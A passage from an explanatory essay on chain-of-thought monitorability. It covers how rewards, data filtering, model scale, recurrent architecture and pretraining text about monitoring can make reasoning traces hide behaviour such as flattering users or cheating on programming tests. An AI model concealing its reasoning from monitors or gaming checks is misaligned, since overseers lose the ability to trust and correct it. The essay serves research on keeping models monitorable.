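In a comparable run without that visibility, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the trace caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

This doesn't contradict the results of Anwar and colleagues. Their reward doesn't penalize an admission, and an admission that predicts the output can raise the score. The effect of training depends on which traces earn more reward, so rewarding traces for looking good can have the opposite effect from rewarding them for being informative.

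One approach is to leave the reasoning trace out of the scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares an unpenalized trace to private thought, where a model has no reason to hide anything, and adds that reinforcement learning selects for traces that help the model reach a good answer. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can still make traces less transparent, because what a model learns about writing acceptable answers can carry over to its reasoning.

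Many developers use training to shape the reasoning trace itself. According to *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness reward covered the trace as well as the answer. Qwen3's developers filtered the fine-tuning data, removing traces that showed guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense.

Such filters may well improve validity, but they can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Suppose the check on answers sometimes accepts an answer that merely flatters the user. A filter that selects for respectable reasoning will discard the traces in which the model admits to flattery and keep those in which it doesn't. A model trained to imitate the remaining traces then learns to flatter without saying so, much as it would if a reward had penalized the admission.

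## Model capability, architecture and the difficulty of the question

Training text and rewards can shape what a model writes in its reasoning trace, but the model's ability determines whether it needs the trace to reach an answer. If one pass through the network is enough, the written steps may not have produced the answer, even if the model was trained on candid reasoning.

A capable model can compute 23 + 19 = 42 before it writes anything. If it then writes 3 + 9 = 12 and a researcher changes the 12 to 13, the model will probably still answer 42. But a model that can do only one or two operations in a forward pass has to use its written results to finish a longer calculation, such as starting with 7, multiplying by 13, adding 28, multiplying by 6 and subtracting 95. The correct results are 91, 119, 714 and finally 619. If a researcher changes the 119 to 129, such a model should continue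 from 129 and answer 679.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a trace gives a rough idea of how often it needs one. If the model answers a share *w* of questions correctly with a trace and a share *u* without one, then it was right only with a trace on at least a share *w* − *u* of the questions. For sums like 23 + 19, both shares are close to 100%, so the difference is close to zero.

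Harder questions don't always make traces more trustworthy. On difficult mathematics problems, Arcuschin and colleagues found traces in which models used illogical shortcuts to make a speculative answer look proven. A trace is probably most informative when the question is too hard to answer in one pass but the model can still do each step. The model may not need the trace on easier questions, and may use it to justify a guess on much harder ones.

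### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Early work measured this dependence with editing tests like those in the first section. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues either cut traces short and asked the model to answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Dependence varied widely between tasks, and larger models often depended less on their traces than smaller ones.

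A larger model may correct for the inserted mistake without saying so, which looks the same as ignoring the trace. The 2023 models also reasoned step by step because a prompt told them to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, argues that such prompting moves more of the relevant computation into language, but that prompted traces are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers train newer reasoning models to write traces that help them reach the right answer, so the 2023 results may not apply directly to these newer models.

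### Trace length, reinforcement learning and model size

In December 2025, OpenAI measured how much a second model, the monitor, could learn about a reasoning model's behavior by reading its traces. OpenAI calls this monitorability. Its 13 evaluations fall into three groups:

- Interventions: the researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to work out why the model's behavior changed.
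- Processes: the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- Outcomes: the output has a property that researchers can check, such as cheating on a programming test, and the monitor has to predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, scores the monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of those it should clear scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

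OpenAI found that monitorability generally rose with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. Changing this setting does not change the training text, the rewards or the network, so none of them can explain the difference. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the data view, at least for how much a trace reveals.

Monitorability changed little overall during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, rising in the early steps and then staying roughly level. OpenAI treats these as only two data points and doesn't rule out a decline in much larger runs.

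Model size mattered more. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning that never appears in the text. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It compared the models at equal capability, for example by matching a large model that thought briefly with a small one that thought at length. The small model's reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. However, the small model uses more computation when it answers and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

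OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests also closely resembled the training tasks. Still, because the experiment varied model size and compute, it is better evidence about scale than a comparison of unrelated released models.

OpenAI recovered some information missing from a model's reasoning trace by asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. This improved the monitor's predictions, especially when the original trace was short. Most of the improvement came from showing the monitor the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, and showing it only the final reply helped less.

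### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI returned to the subject on November 10, 2026, with a study of the whole training process. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and text generated by models. It relates pretraining to monitorability through perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text:

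perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens)).

The average inside the brackets is the pretraining loss from the first section. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raising that probability to 1/3 lowers the perplexity to 3.

The study used two proxies for monitorability.

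| Proxy | What it measures | What can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability without a trace | How well the model solves problems when it writes no steps | Lower perplexity and some architectural changes |
| Controllability | How well the model can control what it writes in its trace | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data |

OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

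A model's ability to solve problems without a written trace shows how much reasoning it could leave out of a trace, but not how much it does leave out. A model that can solve a problem in one pass may still write out its reasoning and use each step. Controllability is also an ability, and a model may have it without using it to make a trace less candid.

Both proxies concern faithfulness, not whether the steps in a trace are true or follow from one another. A more capable model could therefore make fewer mistakes in its traces while those traces reflect its computation less accurately. More capable models don't always produce less faithful traces, however. Arcuschin and colleagues found less rationalization in the most advanced models than in others, although none was entirely free of it.

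In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their traces, and that controllability rose with model size but fell with more post-training. The November study partly conflicts with this, since it found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The effect may depend on the model or on details of the training, so neither result justifies a general rule about post-training.

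Work outside OpenAI supports the link with perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what their fine-tuned versions could do without a reasoning trace. It also argues that architectural improvements can add to this ability. Like other comparisons of existing models, this one can't show that better prediction causes the ability.

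Perplexities are also hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text it predicts. A model that splits words into more pieces can have a lower perplexity per token without predicting the text any better, because it has more tokens to predict and many of them are easy.

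Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimates that the scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So a large part of their progress probably came from outside pretraining. Such gains may affect reasoning traces differently than gains from pretraining do, particularly if they come from teaching models to reason at greater length.

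### What GPT-6 Astra can do without a trace

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's results on 37 sets of tasks when it had to answer without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of these sets.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 84% | 97% |
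| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Neither model needs a reasoning trace to solve the arithmetic problems, so any steps it writes may have no effect on the answer. But even Astra needs a trace for most of the KenKen puzzles. How much an answer depends on its trace therefore varies with both the model and the question, and a single faithfulness score for a model can hide large differences between questions.

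The researchers summarized these results as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. They estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis of the same tasks, based on models up to April 2026, had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

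The estimate of Astra's horizon depends heavily on an assumption, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered that estimate uninformative, so they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets on which Astra's score hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes. Astra also received a different prompt from the earlier models. Its improvement on individual tasks is much more certain than its estimated horizon.

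An improvement from writing a trace doesn't prove that the content of the trace matters. In the same tests, appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem raised Astra's accuracy without a trace by 12.4 percentage points. Like the filler tokens described earlier, the numbers add computation but no information about the problem, so the difference *w* − *u* can include gains from extra text of any kind. The gains on other tasks were smaller, and in one case accuracy fell, so extra text alone is unlikely to account for most of the improvement from a trace on long problems.

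### Why Astra's traces reveal less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning traces are less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests the problem is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

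Astra's shorter responses clearly explain part of its lower monitorability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol in tests of coding agents. But length can't explain all of the difference, because the system card describes Astra's monitorability as significantly lower "across most output token lengths" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

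OpenAI researchers attributed the decline mainly to a jump in intelligence, and said that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the traces was responsible. This fits the mechanism at the start of this section, because a model that can do more in one pass needs to write less. The decline also fits a wider pattern described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

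Critics reply that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain, and general benchmarks give them some support. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) that Astra scored 166 and Sol 162 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its own index. A small increase in overall ability seems unlikely to have caused a large change in what traces reveal.

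But perplexity may be a better guide to unwritten reasoning than overall ability is. Most benchmarks don't limit how much a model writes, so a model could improve greatly at unwritten reasoning while its score barely changed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then very quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. If lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning, as the November study found, Astra could have departed from the earlier trend without any special cause. However, the measurements used little held-out text, and one researcher suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact.

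The other main suspected cause is Astra's architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means that the network passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token. A 100-layer network that runs 40 of its layers a second time performs 140 layers of computation in sequence, with no extra parameters. It can therefore take more steps internally before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

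Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. His figure is good evidence that Astra still has to write out long calculations, since GPT-4 could do little in one pass. It helps less in explaining the decline since Sol, because it doesn't compare Astra's depth with Sol's. Depth also limits only the number of sequential operations, and a better-trained network may do more in each layer.

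Pretraining text might also make a model more guarded in its reasoning traces, even if no reward ever encouraged this. Web pages and research papers now often discuss how AI companies monitor traces, so newer models learn during pretraining that developers read what they write. Critics point out that Astra's monitorability fell most in tests where a candid trace would reveal something undesirable, which wouldn't obviously follow from a general gain in ability. But those tests may also need little written reasoning, in which case the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation as well.

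The evidence for this suggestion is only indirect. In the customer support experiment in the previous section, synthetic documents made a model's traces less candid even though no document contained an example of concealed reasoning, so the effect is at least possible. A direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a model on the same text, but with discussions of monitoring removed for one copy. Training each copy with and without recurrence would also isolate the effect of architecture. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate these effects, especially since, according to the system card, OpenAI also changed the composition of Astra's pretraining data to improve its alignment.

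### Is capability independent of data?

Capability is only partly separate from data composition as an explanation, because training data helps make a model capable. Developers can lower perplexity with a larger network, a better design or better training text. If lower perplexity lets a model answer more questions without written steps, improving the training text can make its reasoning traces less faithful.

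This effect would differ from the one the data view describes. Suppose a developer adds a million clear and correct mathematical explanations to a pretraining set. The share of truthful reasoning in the text goes up, and the model will probably make fewer mistakes in its own traces. But it may also learn to do more of the mathematics in a single forward pass, so its answers depend less on the steps it writes. In that case, the same text would improve accuracy and validity but reduce faithfulness.

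Training data can also make reasoning unnecessary for particular questions. If the training text often states that Rome is farther north than New York, a model can recall the answer without comparing latitudes. The November study's finding about model-generated data also shows that training text can affect controllability, although it is unclear which features of that text are responsible.

Some of the variation has little to do with data. Users can get more informative traces by letting a model think longer, and developers can get them by choosing a smaller model for the same task. Rewarding informative traces in later training can also help, as Anwar and colleagues showed. To find out how much of the remaining variation comes from data, researchers would need to train models to the same perplexity in different ways, some with better text and others with larger networks or more recurrence,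 and then compare how much the models' answers depend on their traces.
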